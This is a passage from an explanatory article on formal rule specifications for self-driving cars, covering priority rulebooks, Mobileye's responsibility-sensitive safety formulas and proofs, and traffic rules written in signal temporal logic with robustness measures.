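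Supporters also claim that rulebooks make it easier to adapt cars to different countries. Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook, with local rules added for each region. Aptiv, which owned nuTonomy when they wrote the paper, says that developers can change the rulebook from country to country without rewriting or retraining the rest of the decision-making system. It also claims that most other operators can't expand into several markets because they lack such a system, but offers no evidence.

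The refinement theorem gives the regional argument only limited support, because many local rules are important. Censi and colleagues give the example of driving on the correct side of the road, which nobody would rank below comfort. But a region that adds this rule above comfort loses the guarantee that earlier preferences survive. The international rulebook could avoid this problem for differences that its designers foresee. For example, it could include a rule about driving on the correct side from the start and let each country determine which side that is.

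Manufacturers would also keep some freedom. Slutsky gives the example of a law that makes avoiding harm to people or property the top priority but doesn't rank staying in the lane against staying away from the kerb. Each company could choose that order, and the theorem guarantees that its choice leaves the legal priorities intact. In the obstacle example, one company's cars might squeeze past and another's might cross the line, and both would obey the law.

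Developers can also learn the lower rules from data. Censi and colleagues propose learning the clearance threshold C₀ from local driving, and claim that even malicious data could not compromise safety as long as the safety rules stay at the top. They are right about the ranking, because a corrupted rule can't make up for a worse score on any rule above it. But the claim assumes that the safety scores are sound, including the predictions of other road users' movements that go into them.

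### Who sets the ranking

Censi and colleagues want national and global regulations to fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They don't think engineers should decide the most important priorities. They put human safety at the top and regard all other priorities between groups of rules as open for discussion.

Because traffic codes seldom rank their own rules, a company that wants to use a rulebook today has to write most of the ranking itself. Some difficult choices also arise within a single rule. A rule against harming people or property, as in Slutsky's example, needs a score that weighs an injury against a damaged car. If legislators put that rule at the top without defining the score, the manufacturer would decide how to weigh the two.

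The number of possible rankings is another obstacle. Chang and colleagues count more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders for the 19 rules in their benchmark. To make the choice manageable, they sort the rules into seven groups, such as road compliance and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. If every group has its own rank, that leaves 5,040 orders. They don't think one order fits all situations. For example, they would let an ambulance on duty put progress above road compliance. The more often the ranking changes with the situation, the more the specification has to include rules for changing it.

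The 2019 rulebook also ranks complete outcomes, including what other road users did, but a planner has to choose before it knows what they will do. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a risk measure, which turns the range of possible violations into one number, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches pedestrians on the pavement at 15 metres per second. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that someone steps out and is hit, with a violation score of 225, the square of the speed at impact. If it slows gently, the score of a collision falls to 175, but the chance rises to 1% because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross. Keeping speed is better by expected violation, at 0.225 against 1.75, but slowing is better by the worst case. A regulator who ranked collision avoidance first without specifying the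 measure would not have settled which the car should do.

### Choosing among incomparable trajectories

A car in front of the obstacle has to choose a trajectory, even if its rulebook doesn't rank b against c. It can't simply treat incomparable trajectories as ties. A planner that compared candidates one at a time might start with c, switch to b because neither is better, and switch to d for the same reason. It would end up with d, which is strictly worse than c.

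nuTonomy's solution was to have developers settle every open priority before the car drove, until the planner had a total order. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, uses the same approach and gives the reason it is legitimate. Any rulebook can be refined into a total order, and the best choice under that order is also optimal under the original rulebook, in the sense that nothing is strictly better. If something were, the refinement would have preserved that preference, and the choice would not have come out best.

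This makes the car's behaviour definite, but it can commit the developer to a stronger preference than the choice required. If a developer ranks clearance above lane keeping just to choose between b and c, then whenever the car is too close to an obstacle, one more centimetre of room justifies any amount of driving over the line.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) requires any two rules to be either ranked or equal, so no rules are incomparable. If two trajectories violate equally important rules, the one with the smaller maximum violation score on those rules ranks higher. If the maximums are the same, the comparison moves to the next priority. Taking a maximum across different rules only makes sense if their scores share a scale, so someone still has to decide how many centimetres of missing clearance are as bad as a second spent over the line.

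A planner can also keep all the unbeaten trajectories and leave the choice to a later step. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for them in a graph of possible paths. The number of unbeaten paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so the algorithm returns a smaller set that represents the rest within a tolerance. In the paper's tests, it was up to about a hundred times faster than finding the exact set.

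The tolerance allows large differences on the lower rules. With a tolerance of 100%, a path that scores 1.9 on the top rule can represent one that scores 1, because 1.9 is less than double. The definition then accepts any score on the lower rules, so the first path could score 200 on the second rule where the other scores 1. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues acknowledge that the paths in the set need not be close to optimal. Even with the exact set, the planner would still need a way to choose one path from it.

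Wongpiromsarn presents the full set of optimal actions as an advantage after a crash, because a court or regulator could check whether the car's action was among them. This check is less informative when the rulebook contains few priorities, because more actions can then count as optimal. Without any priorities between the four rules in the obstacle example, every trajectory except d would count as optimal. That includes trajectory a, which never gets past the obstacle but has the shortest path.

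## The case for a provable safety condition: responsibility-sensitive safety

A rulebook ranks a car's available options, but it can't guarantee that any of them avoids a crash. Mobileye developed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) to keep a crash-free option available. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the fact that no car can rule out being hit. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, can do nothing if one of them drives into it. A car can be sure of avoiding that position only by staying parked. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

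RSS is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It uses formulas to define in advance what counts as reasonable. The formulas have to match human judgement, allow a car to make progress in traffic, and be simple enough to support a proof. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the seemingly careful rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car that followed it would block traffic.

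RSS has five principles:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way when another road user fails to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) compares these principles to a contract between road users. Each car must follow them and may assume that the others will too. To make the principles precise, engineers write a rule for each type of driving situation. Each rule pairs a proper response with a condition that the car can check from current positions and speeds. If the car starts the proper response while the condition still holds, it will not crash.

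### The safe following distance

The simplest rule covers two cars in a single lane. The car in front may brake hard at any moment, and the car behind must be able to stop without hitting it. The safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is the longest delay before the rear car brakes, and a is the most it may accelerate during that delay. After the delay it brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at B at most.

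Hasuo gives example values of 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b (comfortable braking) and 8 m/s² for B (emergency braking), with a response time of 0.3 seconds. The table shows the results of using these values for two cars both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and of repeating the calculation with a response time of one second.

| Term | What it measures | ρ = 0.3 s | ρ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| vᵣρ | Distance the rear car covers at its current speed before braking | 6.0 m | 20.0 m |
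| ½aρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | 0.1 m | 1.0 m |
| (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance | 53.0 m | 60.5 m |
| − v_f²/(2B) | Braking distance of the front car | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| d | Safe distance | 34.1 m | 56.5 m |

With the shorter response time, the result is close to the following distances human drivers learn. The German half-speedometer rule gives 36 metres at this speed, and a two-second gap is 40 metres.

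### Why the distance is sufficient

Hasuo's proof begins with the worst case, in which the front car brakes at B until it stops and the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time after that braking begins. Milder behaviour by either driver leaves more room, so a proof for this case covers the others.

The gap grows while the rear car is slower than the front car and shrinks while it is faster. In the worst case, the rear car can go from slower to faster but never from faster to slower, so the gap is smallest either at the start, when the cars are apart, or when the rear car stops. By the time it stops, the rear car has travelled the sum of the first three terms of the formula. If it was the faster car just before stopping, the front car has already stopped after travelling v_f²/(2B). The formula is the difference between these two distances, so a larger starting gap leaves space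 between the cars.

The proof requires b to be smaller than B. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Each needs 25 metres to stop, so with no response time the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But if the cars started bumper to bumper, they would collide at once, because the rear car is going twice as fast.

This covers a single episode of braking. To show that the car never hits the one in front, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues link the episodes by induction. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, it was safe until that moment, so the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car waits for a safe gap before moving, so the next episode also starts from a safe gap.

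### How much depends on the assumptions

The next table changes one value at a time, with both cars still at 20 m/s.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 16.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 51.8 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 39.1 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 59.1 m |

The rear car's own braking has a large effect, and its engineers can measure it, but they can't know how hard every car it follows can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. A very high B would make such failures rarer, but the car would have to treat every moving vehicle as though it were stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. The researchers want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what each driver may expect of the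 others.

A broken assumption does not always lead to a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 34.1 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 6 m/s, but braking at 4.5 m/s² is enough to stop in time. RSS sets only a minimum for the rear car's braking, and on a dry road the car can brake much harder.

Ice can remove that reserve. Philip Koopman and co-authors objected in 2019 that friction, slopes and differences between vehicles make the braking values hard to guarantee. Under the formula, uneven grip requires a longer safe distance than uniformly poor grip. If neither car can brake at more than 2 m/s², the safe distance falls to 12 metres, because the front car can't stop quickly either. If the front car has reached dry tarmac and can brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car is still on ice and can manage only 2 m/s²,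 the safe distance is 87 metres. A slope matters less on its own. Going down a 10% gradient reduces each car's braking by about 1 m/s², but the rear car can compensate by pressing its brakes harder unless the road is also slippery.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameter values for wet, icy and snowy roads. That answers the objection only if the car recognises the ice before it needs to brake. Otherwise it has to assume poor grip whenever ice is possible, and keep a gap so long that other drivers will pull into it.

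### Sideways distance and dangerous situations

RSS defines a safe lateral distance for cars side by side in much the same way. Both cars may move towards each other during the response time, and each then brakes its sideways motion. For cars that are driving straight or moving towards each other, the safe distance is s₁ + s₂ + μ. Each s is vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b), with sideways values for v, a and b, and the margin μ allows for the small sideways movements that every car makes.

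Suppose μ is 10 cm, the response time is one second, and the sideways values of a and b are 0.2 m/s² and 0.8 m/s². Two cars driving straight need 35 cm between them. If one is already moving towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.13 metres.

A situation is *dangerous* when the distance between two cars is unsafe both lengthwise and sideways. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise, and a car following another in its lane is always too close sideways, but neither is dangerous by itself. Two cars can collide only if both distances have become unsafe, and the one that became unsafe last determines the proper response:

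- If a car has come too close to the car in front, it may accelerate at no more than a during the response time. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again.
- If two cars have come too close sideways, both must stop moving towards each other after the response time.
- If two cars are driving towards each other in one lane, both must brake to a stop. The safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car on the wrong side must brake harder.

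The car in front has a duty too, which is to brake at no more than B.

A driver who cuts in too closely is at fault under these definitions. Before the manoeuvre the cars were close lengthwise but a safe distance apart sideways, so the driver changing lanes has to stop moving across. If that driver carries on, the fifth principle says the other car must brake or move aside if this would prevent the collision, provided that it keeps to its proper response towards everyone else.

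### Junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users

Where two routes cross, one usually has priority. A car on the other route is at a safe distance as long as it can still stop before the crossing. Traffic lights determine which route has priority. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light and enough room to stop must still brake for it.

RSS also assigns routes and priorities to pedestrians. A person standing in a residential street could move off in any direction, so with the example values from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the car must be able to stop outside a circle of 50 cm around them. The car may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, and it may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car can no longer stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

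RSS needs a further assumption when visibility is limited. A building beside a junction could hide a car approaching at very high speed, so a driver who prepared for every possibility would never pull out. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users stay within a maximum speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The car must then approach slowly enough to be safe against anyone travelling at or below that speed.

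### Assigning blame

Under RSS, whoever failed to make the proper response is to blame for a crash. If both drivers could see each other, at least one must have failed, because proper responses from both would have prevented the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user followed the rules, including the rules for limited visibility, nobody would crash.

Blame can still be unclear when a driver's view is blocked. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the car ahead would keep a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The driver who swerved failed to do so but was not in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave open who is responsible.

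Hasuo thinks clear rules about blame could remove a major obstacle for manufacturers, who currently face unpredictable liability. This benefit to manufacturers is also a reason for suspicion, because a company proposed the definition of its own fault. Publishing the formulas and asking regulators to set the values partly addresses this, because anyone with the recorded positions and speeds can then check whether the car complied. But a court could still find that the car should have slowed down beside a waiting pedestrian, even if RSS did not require it.

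### A filter over any planner

Shashua presented the model in October 2017. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) reported that, as a hard rule, the car may issue only commands that keep it in a safe state.

Hasuo describes a way to build this with three components. A complex planner handles normal driving and plans for comfort, progress and fuel economy as well as safety. A much simpler controller carries out the proper responses. A switch checks the RSS conditions and hands control to the simple controller when the car is about to violate them. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the planner starts closing the gap to 25 metres before overtaking. As the gap approaches 34.1 metres, the switch hands control to the simple controller, which brakes. Once the gap has recovered, control returns to the planner.

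The safety proof covers only the switch and the simple controller, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse. Its developers can retrain it without redoing the proof.

Traffic usually involves more than two cars, and checking every combination would take too long. RSS instead checks the other vehicles one at a time. Each may limit the car's acceleration, and the car follows the strictest limit. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up when someone approaches quickly from behind. That requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front, and the planner would then have to check all the vehicles together.

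Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave everything inside these limits to an ordinary reward. The reward can include the distance to other cars, the difference between actual and desired speed, the route, and the comfort of the ride. Their planner chooses among about 10,000 manoeuvres of the kind a driving instructor might suggest, such as following one car or overtaking another. For each manoeuvre, it computes a trajectory, typically about 10 seconds long, and averages the reward over it. In Mobileye's implementation, the planner chooses again every tenth of a second.

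The reward then no longer needs a huge collision penalty, because the filter prevents the collisions it covers regardless of the penalty. The weights still matter, because a planner that keeps driving up to the limit will make the car brake repeatedly. Hasuo warns that proper responses can be harsh, and cites an extension, RSS+, that adjusts the balance between safety and other goals before the car reaches the limit.

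### What RSS leaves out

RSS contains very little traffic law. It uses lanes, signs and lights to determine who has priority, but it has no general rule about speed limits, turn signals, parking or solid lines. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues even suggest 110% of the speed allowed on the road as one of their planner's speed targets. A car could follow RSS and still break the speed limit on every trip, so its designers have to put the rest of the law into the reward, a rulebook or additional constraints.

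RSS also doesn't rank harms. Its fifth principle requires the car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, and Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* puts this duty above the rules on lane lines. But the principle doesn't cover cases where every option leads to a crash. Suppose a car can't stop before it reaches a child who has run into the road, and the only way to miss the child is to scrape the car alongside. The formal definition of an evasive manoeuvre requires the car to keep to its proper response towards all other road users. Scraping the other car doesn't qualify, so RSS would require the car to brake and stay in its lane. Most people would choose the scrape, and a rulebook that put human safety above property would also rank it as the better option.

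Even the safety rules may be incomplete. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) calls the model comprehensive. Hasuo, writing a year earlier, treats a comprehensive set of rules as a distant goal, because each type of situation needs its own condition, response and proof. They disagree partly about what counts as a rule. The 2017 paper has general definitions for junctions, roundabouts and car parks, but Hasuo wants a rigorous proof for each. In a situation with no proven rule, the filter lets the planner drive as well as it can. The car is then no less safe than it would be without RSS, but its safety is not guaranteed.

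### Caution in traffic

A car that always keeps a provably safe distance may be too cautious for busy roads. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the example values give a following distance of 70 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say motorway drivers commonly leave much less than 45 metres at that speed. Other drivers would keep moving into a 70-metre gap, and the car would have to fall back each time to restore it.

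Mobileye replies that every society already accepts some risk to keep traffic moving. Its safety methodology page gives the example of a residential road with parked cars on both sides. The safest car would drive slowly enough to stop for a child who shot out on a fast electric bike, but no human drives that slowly. Mobileye wants regulators to define reasonable risk, and points out that they already do so in part when they set speed limits. RSS makes that decision explicit. If a regulator accepted braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance at 30 m/s would fall from 70 metres to about 31. Braking would be less comfortable, and drivers behind would have less time to react.

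Giving the car more ways to respond can also reduce the safe following distance. Hasuo cites an extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, so it can safely follow more closely when the next lane is free.

Another objection is that avoiding a crash isn't always enough. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may have made a proper response, but it shouldn't stay there. Hasuo and co-authors developed a goal-aware version of RSS, in which proper responses must also reach a goal, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. The proof covers the whole manoeuvre.

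### Errors in perception

All the proofs assume that the car knows where everything is. To show how a small error can matter, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more, but if it is beside the road, the car can drive on. A position error of 5 metres, only 3.3% of the distance, could make the car mistake one case for the other.

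The responsibility-sensitive safety proposal uses three separate sensing systems that vote on whether the situation is dangerous. The car misses a danger only if at least two of them miss it. If each system misses a danger with probability p in an hour of driving, and their errors are independent, the vote misses it with probability at most about 3p². With p at one in 100,000, that is three in ten billion. The proposal's target is one dangerous error of any kind in a billion hours.

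The result depends heavily on the systems failing independently. If two systems fail together ten times as often as they would by chance, the rate rises to three in a billion and misses the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras much more than radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. This engineering claim is plausible, but tests have to support it because the RSS proofs do not establish it.

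### Standards and Mobileye's current position

Mobileye wanted the industry and regulators to adopt a shared model. Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846 among the standards whose drafting involved RSS. The IEEE, an engineering association, published it in 2022. It lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard a car in front might brake. The standard supports the general approach of stating reasonable assumptions openly, but it doesn't require manufacturers to use RSS, and it leaves others to make the most difficult decision, which is what values to choose.

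In August 2026, Mobileye still aimed for zero failures in driving decisions and relied on RSS to achieve this, according to its safety methodology page. For perception, where errors are unavoidable, it aimed only to make failures as rare as possible. "Failure" has a narrow meaning here. If the car ahead brakes harder than RSS assumes and the self-driving car hits it, the crash does not count as a failure of the driving software.

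The company has also adopted a broader test, set out in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024). The whole system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do. It must also eliminate unreasonable risk, and the company must be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement includes crashes where the car is not at fault under RSS, so it can expose assumptions that are too optimistic.

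Meanwhile, Mobileye relies more on learning. It told investors that its simulators can give the driving policy one billion hours of training overnight. It has also introduced a slower system that uses vision-language models to interpret unusual scenes, which it describes as "not necessarily about safety". *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that the company keeps this reasoning separate from fast, safety-critical decisions. A fixed safety condition suits this design because it doesn't depend on how the learned components reach their decisions.

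Outside approval has so far concerned Mobileye's organisation more than its formulas. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system after a year-long review under EU rules. According to Mobileye (2026), the auditors examined its processes, policies and division of responsibilities. Their recommendation is evidence of careful management, but it doesn't establish that the braking values are right or that the car follows them.

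## The case for traffic rules written in temporal logic

RSS covers following distances and right of way but leaves out most of traffic law. Engineers can write the rest in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must hold and when. Once a rule is a formula, a program can check any trajectory against it, whatever software drove the car. With signal temporal logic (STL), the program can also calculate the margin by which the car met or broke the rule.

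### Two simple rules as formulas

An STL formula starts from *predicates*, which are inequalities about measured quantities. Let l be the distance from the car's left side to the left lane boundary, and r the distance from its right side to the right boundary. Either distance becomes negative when the car crosses the line. The operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment. The rule "always stay between the lane boundaries" is then

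G(l ≥ 0 ∧ r ≥ 0),

where ∧ means "and". The operator F ("finally") means that a condition holds at one moment at least. If s is how far the car has got beyond the obstacle, with a negative value while the obstacle is still ahead, the rule "eventually pass the obstacle" is

F(s ≥ 0).

Halder and colleagues write lane keeping and progress this way. Adding a time interval makes the rule stricter. For example, F[0,10](s ≥ 0) requires the car to get past within ten seconds.

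The operator U ("until") links two conditions. If g is the length of clear road in the oncoming lane, (l ≥ 0) U (g ≥ 100) requires the car not to cross the line on its left until it has 100 metres of clear road. It also requires that gap to appear eventually, so a car that waits for ever for a gap violates the formula. Operators can also be nested. F(s ≥ 0 ∧ F(l ≥ 0)) means that the car passes the obstacle and is inside the left boundary at that moment or later. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ⇒ for "if … then".

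STL is closely related to linear temporal logic (LTL) and metric temporal logic (MTL). LTL has the same operators without time intervals. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a large language model to turn traffic rules into formulas, avoids LTL because it can't express durations. MTL adds the intervals, but engineers often apply it to statements that are either true or false, whereas STL works with measured values.

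### From a traffic code to a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues turned German motorway rules into MTL formulas in four steps. They gathered the relevant laws, court decisions and legal advice, restated each rule in precise everyday language, defined the predicates it needs, and combined these into a formula. Lawyers can check the restated rule without reading any logic. Maierhofer and colleagues also argue that self-driving cars can have more exact rules than human drivers. Traffic law is vague partly because courts often judge cases with little evidence, but a self-driving car records the traffic around it.

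Their rule on safe distance draws on section 4(1) of the German traffic code and article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention. In its restated form, a car must stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap unsafe, the car has a fixed time t_c, counted from the start of the cut-in, to restore it. With shortened names for the predicates, the formula is

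G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,t_c](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)) ⇒ safe_distance ).

Two of the operators refer to the past. P means "at the previous time step", so cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) is true only at the moment a cut-in begins. O means "at least once during an interval that ends now". The whole formula therefore requires a safe gap whenever the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane and has not begun to cut in during the last t_c seconds. The car applies the formula separately to each vehicle within sensor range, so a cut-in by one vehicle doesn't excuse the car from keeping its distance from the others.

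*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) follows Rizaldi and colleagues in separating the logical structure of a rule from the exact meaning of its predicates. Each predicate in the safe-distance rule required a decision about its meaning. Maierhofer and colleagues treat two vehicles as sharing a lane if both occupy any part of it. A car with one wheel over the line is therefore in two lanes and must keep a safe distance in both. "Suddenly stop" could mean hard braking or an instant stop. With Hasuo's example values for RSS, assuming an instant stop adds 25 metres to the safe distance at 20 m/s.

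Whoever writes the rule must also choose a value for the grace period t_c. Suppose the RSS distance defines a safe gap, and one car cuts in 20 metres ahead of another while both are travelling at 20 m/s. If the rear car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the gap grows while the required distance shrinks, and the gap is safe again after about 2.3 seconds. The rear car has then broken the rule if the grace period is two seconds, but complied if it is three.

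The logical structure also involves choices. The restated rule grants the grace period only when a cut-in has made the gap unsafe, but the formula grants it after every cut-in. After a cut-in that left a safe gap, a car could therefore make the gap unsafe, as long as it restored a safe gap in time. It could even hit the other vehicle within the grace period without breaking this rule, so the rulebook or planner needs a separate rule against collisions.

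A formula can also be stricter than the law. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) formalize the German "no overtaking" sign as a duty to stay in the rightmost lane. A car alone on the road would break this rule by driving in the left lane, even though it overtakes nobody. The researchers chose this version "for maximum compliance", and a car's lane is much easier to check than whether it is overtaking.

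Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Writing the formulas is feasible, but reading them is harder. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret STL specifications, so the plain-language version of each rule is important. A reviewer who compared only the formula with the statute could easily miss the difference in the grace period.

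### Robustness

Robustness measures how far a trajectory is from the boundary between complying with a rule and breaking it. For a predicate such as l ≥ 0, robustness is the value of l. For example, a speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) can be written as G(13.9 − v ≥ 0) and applied to a car whose speed is measured at three moments.

| Moment | Speed (m/s) | Limit minus speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 0.9 |
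| 2 | 14.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.4 |

"Globally" takes the smallest value, because the worst moment determines whether the car kept the rule. The robustness is therefore −0.6, which means the car exceeded the limit by up to 0.6 m/s. Halder and colleagues turn a negative robustness into a violation score by removing the minus sign, and give every trajectory with a positive robustness a score of zero.

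"Finally" takes the largest value, because the condition only has to hold once. If the rule had been to drive within the limit at some point, the robustness would have been 0.9. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For "until", the program calculates a value for each moment at which the second condition might end the wait. This value is the smaller of the second condition's value at that moment and the first condition's lowest value before it. The program then takes the largest of these results.

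A positive value is a margin for error. If the second speed had been 13.2 m/s, the robustness would have been 0.4, and measurement errors of less than 0.4 m/s could not have changed the verdict. A yes/no check would give the same answer for a car that barely complied and one that complied by a wide margin.

### What the worst moment leaves out

A car that drove at 14.5 m/s for a whole minute would also have a robustness of −0.6. Halder and colleagues found the same problem in their scenario with the broken-down vehicle. Two trajectories cross the lane boundary equally far, but only one returns to the lane. Standard robustness gives both the same value for lane keeping. If a planner relies on this value, bringing the car back sooner doesn't improve its result, because a shorter violation doesn't improve the worst moment.

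Joining rules with "and" creates another problem, because the joint robustness is then the minimum of quantities with different units. Suppose a car exceeds the speed limit by 0.6 m/s and the lane boundary by 0.5 metres. The joint robustness is −0.6, and correcting the lane position would not change it. If the engineer measured the lane violation in centimetres, the result would be −50, and the speed would no longer affect it. Dividing each value by a typical size removes the units, but choosing those sizes amounts to choosing weights.

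The robustness value of an "if … then" rule can make a serious violation look minor. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the values for "not A" and "B". Suppose an STL version of the safe-distance rule applies when a car is in another vehicle's lane, and measures that condition by how far the car extends into the lane. If the car is 10 cm into the lane and 15 metres too close, the robustness is −0.1, because moving 10 cm sideways would be enough to comply. This correctly measures the smallest change needed but poorly reflects how dangerously the car is following.

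Researchers have proposed many other definitions of robustness. Time robustness measures the duration of a violation instead of its size, so it can't distinguish a slight excess from a large one. Other versions average over time, which accounts for both duration and size. But they often also average over rules joined by "and", so compliance with one rule can partly cancel a violation of another. In Halder and colleagues' example, two rules with values of −100 and 0.1 have an average of about −50.

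Halder and colleagues combine a violation's size and duration within each predicate, and keep the ordinary minimum for joining rules. At each moment of the violation, they add its current size to a weight w times the fraction of the planning period that has passed since it began. The largest sum is the violation score. In a ten-second plan with w set to 1 m/s, a car that is 0.6 m/s over the speed limit for an instant scores 0.6, and one that stays 0.6 m/s over for four seconds scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0.

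This gives the planner a reason to end a violation early. It also introduces a weight, w, which sets how much extra speed is as bad as extra time over the limit. Halder and colleagues consider w easy to set because it concerns only one predicate. When there are several violations, the measure still counts only the worst, so a car that briefly breaks the limit five times scores the same as one that does so once.

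### When the car can't satisfy every formula

An engineer can resolve some conflicts in advance by writing exceptions into the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues do this in their rule against driving faster than vehicles in a lane to the left. The rule has three exceptions:

- the vehicle on the left is in a queue, slow traffic or congestion, and the car is only slightly faster;
- a broad lane marking separates the two;
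- the car is on an access ramp, and the vehicle on the left is in freely moving traffic on the main carriageway.

Their formula puts these exceptions after the "then", as alternatives to driving no faster. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts exceptions in the "if" part, as Maierhofer and colleagues do with the grace period. The two forms are equivalent, because "if A, then B or E" is true in the same cases as "if A and not E, then B".

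When a rule's exceptions are written down, a car that uses one doesn't break the rule, and a lawyer can review each exception beforehand. But written exceptions don't cover unforeseen cases. For example, a rule from Maierhofer and colleagues forbids stopping on a motorway unless the car is in congestion or the vehicle directly ahead is standing still, so a car that stops for a fallen tree violates it.

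The alternative is minimum-violation planning, which leaves the rules as they are. In the system that Halder and colleagues describe, an ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every formula. If it fails, a second program may try to repair its plan. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if that fails too. Because its plan breaks rules by design, Halder and colleagues recommend having it approved, for example by a safety operator or an automated verification system. If approval is refused, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

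To minimize violations, the planner needs a ranking of the rules by importance, but STL doesn't rank separate formulas, even when they are joined with "and". Suppose an obstacle blocks part of the lane, and the car must go one metre over the line to miss it. If the car stays in its lane, it overlaps the obstacle by a metre, so the joint robustness of "don't hit the obstacle" and "stay in the lane" is −1. If the car clears the obstacle, it is a metre over the line, and the joint robustness is again −1. The best available value is −0.5, so a planner that maximizes joint robustness would send the car half a metre over the line, where it would still hit the obstacle.

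Some versions of STL add weights to parts of a formula. Halder and colleagues instead sort each violation into intervals of severity, then rank the formulas outside STL. Manas and colleagues mention early work in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, that separates a driver's justified violations of an obligation from ordinary ones. Somebody must still decide what counts as a justification.

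### Using a formula as a reward

Engineers could use robustness as the reward in reinforcement learning instead of inventing a score for each rule. But standard training maximizes a total over time steps, while a "globally" rule depends on the worst step. If the reward in the speed example is the limit minus the speed at each moment, the total is 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is positive even though the car broke the limit. Giving no reward for compliance would prevent the moments under the limit from cancelling the violation, but the car would then not learn to keep a margin.

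Another difficulty is that compliance depends on the past, while standard methods assume that the car's current inputs contain everything relevant. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must visit region A and then region B. The robot can't choose where to go next without a record of whether it has been to A. The safe-distance rule also depends on history. A car 20 metres behind another may be complying if the other vehicle cut in a second ago, but breaking the rule if it cut in ten seconds ago, even when the positions and speeds are identical.

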